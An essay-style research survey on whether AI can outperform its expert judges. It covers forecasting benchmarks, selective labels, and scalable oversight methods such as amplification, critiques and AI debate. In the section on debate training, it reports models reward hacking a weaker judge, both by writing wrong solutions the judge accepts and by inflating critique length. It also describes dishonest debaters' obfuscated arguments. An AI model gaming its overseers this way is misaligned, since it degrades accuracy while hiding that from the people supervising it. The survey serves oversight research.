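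ForecastBench reports accuracy as an index, $100\times(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$, adjusted for question difficulty. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. When Harford wrote in October, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Harford considers the superforecasters' score far better than guessing but far from perfect, and places ordinary people and ordinary language models much closer to guessing than to perfection.

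The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals led by an average of 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer and was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

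Pooling the bots' forecasts helped only up to a point. In the spring, the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed them by about 2. In the summer, the median of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. Most of those bots were weaker than the top ten, and a median gives every forecast equal weight. Averaging looked better in the earlier example of grant reviewers because the reviewers were all equally accurate.

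In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who had doubted that the AI systems would catch up, thinks they did because they can do a week of human research in half an hour, even though their judgment is generally worse than people's. Where a person relies on intuition to save time, a system can look up how often similar events have happened. One agent, built by a company de Neufville now works with, read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

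Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the claim of parity on ForecastBench. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, working largely alone, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. Superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, which makes the forecasts more accurate. Good Judgment also thinks that many of the questions favour systems that are good at looking up data. The Forecasting Research Institute had already warned that the statistical adjustment between old and new questions becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that if the new round was like the last one, its results would go out of date too. Metaculus avoids this problem, and its results also suggest near-parity, at least on questions resolved within a few months.

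Another objection is that AI systems may be copying people. On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, and Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous Dominus, analysed 423,396 forecasts on such questions. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus corrected for testing so many. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the index without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9.

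Dominus is too harsh in describing the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, because the test compared them with the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Measured against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying it. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the appropriate standard because the competing systems have tools, which they could presumably use to look it up. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and at least some used them.

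A market price is pooled human judgment, so beating it is roughly the medium sense of "better than the judges". Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating it convincingly, with scores of 76.6 and 75.6. So there is good evidence that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, but much less evidence that they improve on what people collectively know.

### Training on outcomes instead of expert labels

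The same approach works outside forecasting whenever somebody records what the experts were trying to assess. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, and Black patients in the United States tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain comes either from something outside the knee or from something in the knee that the grades don't reflect.

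Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict the patient's reported pain from an X-ray, instead of the radiologist's grade. The training data covered 2,877 people and the test data another 1,295, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grades left out, and training a network only to reproduce the grades would not have optimized it to find that information.

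Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) did something similar with bail in New York City, where a court decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They trained an algorithm to predict whether released defendants would miss their court dates, without teaching it what the courts had decided. In their simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. (They use "crime" as shorthand that includes missed court dates.)

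### Cases whose outcome nobody sees

Nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a court date if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes the algorithm is supposed to predict. This problem is called *selective labels*, because the judges' decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

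Suppose 100 defendants have identical case files. The court notices that 50 of them have brought their families, releases those 50 and jails the rest. Five of the 50 released defendants (10%) miss their court date, but 20 of the 50 in jail (40%) would have missed theirs. If the court had released all 100, 25% would have missed their date. A learner trained only on the case files and the known outcomes estimates 10% for the whole group and recommends releasing everyone.

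*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes the probability of the outcome given the recorded facts, $P(Y|X)$, which we want, from $P(Y|X,D=1)$, which the learner estimates using only cases that the human decision $D$ let through. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Without further assumptions, the known outcomes establish only that between 5 and 55 of the 100 defendants would miss their court date, because anywhere from none to all of the 50 in jail might. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for comparing algorithms with human deciders who may know more than the records contain. It gets exact answers only by assuming, among other things, that cases with the same records are alike whether or not their outcome is known.

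Kleinberg and colleagues could partly avoid the problem because some courts are more lenient than others and cases reach them more or less at random. They took the defendants whom lenient courts had released and had the algorithm choose which ones to jail, until it had jailed as many people as a stricter court would. They knew the outcome for everyone in this comparison. But for defendants whom even lenient courts jail, they still had to assume that people with similar records behave similarly.

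Disagreement between judges is useful here, although it makes each judge less reliable. If reviewers' scores contain a lot of random error, some weak proposals get funded, so a learner can observe the results of projects that a perfectly consistent panel would have rejected. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) cites a related finding that an algorithm can improve on human decisions despite selective labels if the decisions are noisy enough. A funder could create such data deliberately by funding a few proposals at random.

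Where judges all agree, there may be no outcomes to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests that the learner should copy people where they are very confident and learn from outcomes elsewhere. This is sensible, but the learner then inherits the confident judges' mistakes. *Bias In, Bias Out?* warns against filling in the missing outcomes by recording every rejected case as a failure, which teaches the learner the judges' bias directly.

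Medicine has the same problem when doctors order the definitive test only for patients they already suspect of having a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem in predicting acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Whether a patient has a confirmed diagnosis depends partly on doctors' judgment and on what the hospital can afford.

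### Recorded outcomes that differ from the target

Even a complete record may measure the wrong thing. Courts record arrests, not crimes, and arrests depend on where the police patrol. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that giving an algorithm more information can make it worse. Adding a defendant's neighbourhood may improve predictions of arrest, because the police are there more often, but make predictions of crime less accurate. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* mentions research in which using health costs to decide who needs care put Black patients at a disadvantage. Costs understate the needs of people who receive less care for the same illness.

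An outcome corrects an error that judges share only if the cause of that error doesn't also affect the outcome. For research grants, citations are the obvious outcome to use, since they are easy to count and arrive within a few years. But they don't correct the reviewers' error if reviewers and the scientists citing the work both overrate fashionable topics. A learner trained on citations would then overrate fashionable proposals too, and would seem right when checked against citation counts.

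### Questions that resolve late or never

A funder choosing between proposals needs to know what each project would achieve if it received the money. This is a conditional forecast, which can be checked only for the projects that go ahead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

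A correct conditional forecast may still not answer the funder's question. If money tends to go to excellent laboratories, funded projects will succeed more often even if the laboratories would have done the same work without the grant. The funder wants to know what difference the money makes, but nobody can observe that for a single project, so a prediction market can't pay out on it. Alexander describes an attempt to test AI systems on causal questions with the strategy game Freeciv. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows, as often as they like. It is uncertain whether skill at this carries over to real policies.

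The answer to a question about the year 2126 will arrive too late to train or test anyone alive now. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", a way of finding nearer events that would change people's estimate of a distant one. Forecasters can then build a track record on the nearer events, but people must still judge how much those events should change the long-term forecast.

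A good record on one kind of question also doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one within months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had. We can identify these errors only because the outcomes are already known.

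### Markets that resolve on a later forecast

Srinivasan (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposes a market that pays people without waiting for the event. Participants report their forecasts one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a certain probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and all but a few participants receive a payment that depends on how close their own forecast was to it. If the last forecast is $f$, someone who reported $q$ receives a score of

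$$f\ln q+(1-f)\ln(1-q)$$

Suppose a participant believes that an event has a 70% chance. The last forecaster will know everything reported so far and perhaps more, but the participant can't predict whether the extra information will raise or lower the forecast, and so expects the last forecast $f$ to average 70%. (Anyone who expected it to average 80% should already have moved to 80%.) The expected score for reporting $q$ is therefore $0.7\ln q+0.3\ln(1-q)$, the same as the logarithmic rule would give if the event itself settled the market. This score is highest at $q=0.7$, where it is −0.61, compared with −0.76 at $q=0.9$.

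Srinivasan proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if they expect everyone else to be honest. As in peer prediction, the result depends on that expectation, and the market pays participants for repeating a shared mistake that an actual outcome could have exposed.

### What no outcome can settle

The two bail simulations describe different improvements, less crime or fewer people in jail. A city can learn from outcomes how much of one it could trade for the other, but not how many missed court dates would justify jailing a person whom no court has convicted. Similarly, even with perfect forecasts, a funder would still have to choose between a project that would probably help a few very sick people soon and one that might help many people slightly in 30 years.

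A forecast of what people will later think of such a choice can't establish whether the choice was right, because those people might be mistaken too. For example, a market could take bets on whether most people in 2050 will approve of how their predecessors spent research money, and a survey in 2050 could settle them, but the survey would only show what people think at that time.

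## Giving the judges help

Reviewers who overrate exaggerated results would presumably score them more accurately if somebody pointed out the exaggeration. *Scalable oversight* means helping people judge work that they couldn't judge well unaided. Such help raises the limit that judges' errors place on the learner, but doesn't remove it.

In the grant example, the ceiling depends on the reviewers' shared error, which help can increase. Suppose every reviewer uses the same AI assistant, which reduces individual errors from 15 points to 8. The assistant also makes mistakes, typically of 6 points, which all the reviewers accept and which are unrelated to the 5 points of error they already share. Each reviewer is now typically off by 11.2 points instead of 15.8. But the shared error has risen from 5 points to 7.8, so the ideal learner is less accurate than before.

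The main proposals are easiest to compare on a single task. A person has one afternoon to decide whether a 300-page consultants' report makes a sound argument that a city should build a tram line instead of buying more buses. The person doesn't know that a table on page 212 counts some passengers twice, and that without the double counting the tram wouldn't attract enough people to justify its cost.

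### Splitting the question into parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, which repeats four steps:

1. The person splits a question into smaller ones, such as how many people would use the tram and what it would cost.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
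4. The model trains to give that combined answer directly.

At first the model is useless, and it learns only what the person can answer alone, such as whether a column of figures adds up. The person can then leave such questions to the model and answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns in turn. The model is still imitating a person, but one who now has a team of assistants. If every question splits into five, six levels of splitting produce 15,625 small questions, but the person never has to combine more than five answers at a time.

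The method needs questions that split into parts a person can judge. Christiano and colleagues assume only that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone, even if only slightly. For the tram report, someone has to think to ask whether any passenger appears in two rows of the table. If the mistake can be seen only by considering the timetable and the forecast together, it may not show up in any single part.

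Mistakes can also accumulate. If the smallest answers are each right 99% of the time, and each higher answer needs five answers from the level below to be right, then answers one level up are right 95% of the time. Two levels up the figure is 78%, and three levels up it is 28%, unless someone notices the mistakes along the way.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computing puzzles. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after as many as 63 shuffles. A simple program took the person's place. It split a question about 40 shuffles into two simpler ones, first where the item would be after 20 shuffles, and then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. But the program always split the questions sensibly and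 got true answers to the simplest ones, so the researchers acknowledge that the results are not evidence that people can split up real problems.

### Rating work with trained helpers

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Jan Leike and others, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which a person rates finished work instead of assembling it. A developer first trains models on narrow jobs that the person can rate alone, such as summarising a chapter or comparing a table with its source. The person then uses these helpers to rate another model's reviews of whole forecasts, and uses that reviewer to help rate a third model's complete policy reports. Each round is ordinary preference learning with a better-informed judge. Because the person only rates the reports, the model that writes them can discover arguments that neither the person nor the helpers would have thought of.

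For this to work, each helper's job must be simpler than the job it supports, and together the helpers must check everything that matters. If no helper looks for double counting, inflated passenger forecasts will make a report look better, and training will encourage such forecasts. Leike and his co-authors suggest having one model propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. They leave open whether the mistakes of early helpers grow or shrink in later rounds.

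### Pointing out flaws

A person who couldn't find the double counting in an afternoon could confirm it in a few minutes if told which table and rows to check. So a model that writes critiques doesn't have to assess the whole report, as long as the report's flaws are the kind it can find and show to that person.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looked for flaws in answers with or without a model's critiques. With the critiques, they found more flaws at every level of severity, although most of the additional ones were minor, and they rated the answers lower. They edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they used. Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, and a model can invent flaws. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) cite a finding that larger models are better critics but produce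 work that is harder to criticise, so it is uncertain whether models' skill as critics grows as fast as the difficulty of criticising their work.

### Letting two models argue

Critiques can be wrong, so they need to be criticised too. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this into a game between two models. Both state an answer to the question, then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

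Suppose Alice says that the consultants' argument is sound. Bob replies that the table on page 212 counts passengers twice. Alice answers that a footnote corrects for this, and Bob answers that the footnote covers only weekends. The person reads the footnote and finds that Bob is right. The person has to check only one footnote instead of 300 pages, because each model chose the point that seemed most likely to win.

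Irving and colleagues base their debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model trained to win does best by being honest. Neither model has to defend a falsehood, since both may choose the same answer. After training, the person can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

### What perfect debaters could prove to a limited judge

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. They replace the person with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge can answer some questions alone. With one statement from Alice, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. Every further statement extends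 the range. When Alice speaks first and both play perfectly, she wins on question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\ H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$$

In words, Alice can make a statement $x_0$ that leaves her with an answer ($x_2$) to any reply from Bob ($x_1$), and so on, so that the judge sides with her at the end. If the number of statements may also grow polynomially, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

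A check of the tram's budget shows how such a weak judge can do so much. Alice claims that 1,024 contracts add up to €500 million, and Bob says the total is wrong. Alice must state a subtotal for each half of the contracts, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to €500 million. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after ten rounds one contract is left, which the judge looks up. The judge has done ten additions and read one contract. Thirty rounds would be enough for a billion contracts. If Alice's total is right and she gives true subtotals, Bob has no false subtotal to pick.

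*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a debate the judge must inspect, and concludes that complex tasks may need very few human judgments. But its theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the question has a definite answer, and that the judge has a procedure that leads to that answer under perfect play and follows it without mistakes.

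*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human mistakes in a related setting, where a person questions one model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. Anyone who uses the method has to supply both rates.

Mistakes that people share are a bigger problem. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to correct it. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, but a vote doesn't help if the others believe the same falsehood. Irving has since written that systematic human bias could make debate fail even if training worked perfectly. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lists this bias among the open problems for debate.

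### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power also matters. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument that both sides knew to be wrong, although neither knew which step was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

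Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A standard test can prove that it has prime factors smaller than itself without finding them. To deny this, a dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which could also factor the number, which is extremely hard. If the dishonest debater splits the claims further, the honest one faces the same difficulty at every step. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work in practice, but they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied.

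Suppose the case for the tram rests on 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because sound ones can be as long and depend as much on every step. Experts also know many things they can't justify to a layperson step by step. An engineer who has seen many passenger forecasts may be rightly confident that this one is too high, yet have no short argument that would win a debate.

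*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) designs debates in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this argument can be far too long to write, even when the model's own computation is short.

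A later proposal, *prover–estimator debate*, doesn't require the whole argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob no longer has to find the false step. If he suspects that something is wrong, he can give low probabilities, and he wins if Alice can't show that any of them is unreasonable.

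They prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win too, but only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. Suppose the case for the tram needs 100 independent claims to be true. The conclusion has a probability of 90% if each claim has a probability of 99.9%, but only 37% if each has a probability of 99%. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely, so Bob can defeat this argument even if it is correct. A forecast that adds up passengers from 100 districts is much more stable, because an error of 1% in every district changes the total by only 1%.

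The method therefore rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this. The proof still assumes that humans answer accurately at the end of the debate, and it doesn't guarantee that training will produce debaters who play well.

### Judges who lack the evidence and judges who have it

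To test debate, experimenters need a judge who knows less than the debaters, and they can create one by hiding evidence. Irving and colleagues showed two programs a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The honest program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing six pixels between them. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest program won 88.9% of the debates. When the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest program won 74.4%.

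In 2024 Akbir Khan and others did something similar with language models, which debated questions about a story the judge couldn't read. Both human and AI judges did better with a debate than with a *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' answers further. The same year, Zachary Kenton and others gave AI judges all the information the debaters had, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So part of the benefit in Khan's study probably came from the debaters quoting the story. For the tram report, debate would more reliably help a person who had no time to read page 212 than one who had read it and missed the mistake.

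Elasky and colleagues examined when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model attempted programming problems or visual puzzles, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs of models and had no clear effect for the other two.

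Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely noting them. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening verdict, and further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but in these tests debate was hardly better than a single good critique.

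Oversight also gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. Elasky and colleagues summarise work by Joshua Engels and others, who in 2025 derived scaling laws for oversight from four games: debate, the party game Mafia, detecting hidden backdoors in code, and war games. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. In all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. For a given gap, it succeeded most often in debate.

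### People with beliefs of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a topic where people already held strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Participants answered, questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. The correct answers came from experts who had checked the claims against scientific papers.

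| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all participants | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, all participants | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptics | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups by seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for the mainstream group but small and not statistically significant for the sceptics.

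The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which few real advisers do. Going by Rahman and colleagues' figures, people were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they had reacted the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would have done better than with the debates. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when the adviser might have a reason to mislead.

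*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study with human judges, is less encouraging about how much debate achieves. Its five experiments, with 507 people in total, covered little-known subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Participants chose between two specific statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

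Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while with a consultant it stayed roughly the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group happened to start ten points lower. Random guessing after the debate would have produced about half of the group's gain by raising its accuracy to 50%.

Combining several people's answers worked better. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after the debates, up from 45.8% before. Letting people discuss a debate afterwards didn't make them more accurate. Across the debate and discussion groups, participants were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, but 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident.

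Results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer (16.5%) than an incorrect one (8.6%). In panels of different models, they were less likely to abandon a correct answer (11.1%) than an incorrect one (27.8%). This suggests that discussion among copies of the same model spreads the majority's view whether or not it is right.

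### Training a model through debate

These studies tested debate as a way to inform judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it for its original purpose, training a model. The model attempted competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether its answers were correct. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

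| | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Model trained on the judge's verdicts | 72.6% |
| Model trained on the judge's verdicts after a critique | 74.7% |
| Model trained on correct answers | 77.3% |

Both models trained by the judge, one with debate and one without a critic, became better at the task than the judge, as in weak-to-strong generalization. Kenton and colleagues report that debate closed 45% of the gap, measuring from the accuracy of the model trained without a critic. If we measure from the judge's own accuracy, as Burns and colleagues would, training without a critic closed 56% of the gap and debate closed 76%.

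Without a critic, the model later learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though that limit can leave too little room for a good explanation. They think models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

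### Questions whose answer nobody has

In all these tests, the experimenters knew the answer and withheld it from the judge. This is the only way to count the judge's mistakes, but it makes the tests different from cases where nobody knows the answer. One of the two debaters usually defends an answer known to be false. The experimenters can also use the answers to improve the method, as Kenton and colleagues could when they checked that their word limit worked.

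Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether a critic recognises mistakes better than the judge does before relying on the critic. That test also needs correct answers. A city could run it on old passenger forecasts for transport lines, since it knows how many passengers the lines eventually carried. The critic might then do well on the new report because the report contains the same kinds of mistakes. Elasky and colleagues call it an untested hypothesis that their results carry over to tasks where no program can check the answer.

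The source of the answer key limits what a test can show. Rahman and colleagues counted an answer as right if it agreed with the experts who had checked the claim. Their experiment shows that debate can bring laypeople closer to expert opinion, but it couldn't have detected debate leading someone to see that the experts were wrong. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

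Researchers can spot some bad debates without knowing the right answer. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If every statement changes the judge's mind, even at the end, the debate hasn't settled anything. Researchers can also change the order of speakers and see whether the verdict changes. But a judge who reaches the same false conclusion every time would pass both checks.

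### Debates about values

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on every fact about the tram. It would shorten 20,000 people's journeys by ten minutes a day, and the city would have to demolish 40 homes to build it. They still disagree about whether the city should build it.

With amplification, the person decides how to weigh the journeys against the homes when combining the answers to smaller questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this step involves value judgments, and hope the model will learn them from the person. The model therefore applies that person's values to a better understanding of the facts. If the person gives too little weight to the people in the 40 homes, the model will too.

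In debate, the theorem's formula is true if Alice can win over judge $H$ whatever Bob replies, and perfect debaters show whether it is true for any given judge. In the budget example, their answer is also the truth about the budget, because the judge finishes by looking up a contract. In the dispute about the homes, the judge finishes by consulting their own sense of what matters, so a perfect debate shows which position can be defended before this judge against every objection.

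This is still better than a sales pitch, because Bob can correct a judge who wrongly believes that the residents would get no compensation, or point out that the judge opposed a similar demolition in a richer district. But the answer that survives such objections is the truth about what the city should do only if surviving them makes an answer right, or is a reliable sign that it is right. Whether either is so is part of the dispute over idealised judgment. Irving and colleagues ask whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral views, and note that one can doubt this while believing that debate works for telling cats from dogs.

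Some evidence suggests that persuasion can depend on things other than the merits of a case. In an earlier study that used subjective questions, Carro and colleagues found that judges can favour whichever debater speaks second, and that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for a position they already favour. Holding each debate in both orders deals with the first problem. The second is harder to fix because two copies of one model favour the same side, so the judge may mistake better advocacy for a better case.

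In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human judges, rejects the argument that a method for getting truthful answers would be enough because we could then ask a model what the right thing to do is. A city that wanted to ask anyway could hold the debate before several juries, including one of people from the 40 homes. If the juries disagreed after hearing the same facts, the city would still have to decide whose judgment should count.

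## Whether "better than the experts" is defined when experts disagree

Juries that hear the same facts about the tram may still disagree about whether the city should demolish 40 homes to build it. If a learner recommends building the line, some jurors will think its recommendation is worse than their own. Whether they are right depends on the target, and there are five main candidates:

- a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment
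- the view of most experts
- the view that experts will later reach
- *idealised judgment*, which is what a judge would conclude with full information, enough time and no reasoning errors
- a standard that differs from person to person

These targets give different results in the following disputes. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) use the trolley and diamond examples in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*.

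- **The knee.** Three of five doctors think that a patient's swollen knee isn't infected, and two think it is.
- **The trolley.** A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a large man off a bridge into its path, which would kill him. People disagree about whether the bystander may push him.
- **The poems.** Critics disagree about which of two poems about a goldfish is better.
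- **The diamond.** Emma has a diamond in her pocket. A thief takes it, and someone else slips in another before she notices. Emma is right that there is a diamond in her pocket, but does she know it? Philosophers use such cases to test theories of knowledge, and they still disagree about which theory is correct.

### Testing the five targets

A knee either contains harmful bacteria or it doesn't, so a learner that classifies it as infected can be right when most doctors are wrong, and a fluid sample from the joint could prove it. People dispute whether trolley problems, the quality of poems and the nature of knowledge also involve facts that are independent of what experts think. If they do, a learner could be right about them when every expert is wrong, but no laboratory test would confirm it.

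The majority view is a poor target for the diagnosis, because a vote doesn't change what is in the knee. In ethics, using it as the target implies that anyone who condemns a widely accepted practice is wrong until most experts agree with them. It is more plausible for the poems, if "better" only means that more critics like one than the other. In Emma's case, most speakers can hardly be wrong about how they use the word "know", but the theory most philosophers accept to explain that use could be wrong. Where the majority view is the target, a learner can at best match it.

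If the target is the view that experts will later reach, a learner can be right before they are. The doctors will probably agree once the knee heals or gets worse. But opinions about poems and theories can also change with fashion. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), thought time was a better test of poetry than of philosophy, because Aristotle, Plato and Descartes had each given way to later thinkers while Virgil had kept his readers. Yet Hume also thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan as highly as the essayist Joseph Addison, and later readers have largely reversed that verdict. They could change their minds again, so the target has to specify the date at which expert opinion will be measured.

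The idea of idealised judgment adds nothing in the diagnosis case, since a doctor with full information would know about the bacteria. It matters more for the trolley, the poems and the diamond, because all the experts could be wrong about them even if there is no fact beyond what people would judge under ideal conditions.

A standard that differs from person to person suits matters of taste. As the philosopher Kirwin notes, if one person likes vanilla ice cream and another likes peanut-butter-cup, it would be strange to insist that one of them is wrong. If poetry is also a matter of taste, a learner can do better than a critic by predicting more accurately which poem a particular reader will enjoy, but it can't identify one poem as better for everyone. Such a standard is harder to accept in the trolley case, because the person who pushes the man and the person who condemns the push could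 both be right, and it makes no sense in the knee case.

### Three critics and no majority ranking

Sometimes there isn't even a majority view to match. Suppose three critics rank three poems:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | sonnet | ballad | haiku |
| Ben | ballad | haiku | sonnet |
| Cai | haiku | sonnet | ballad |

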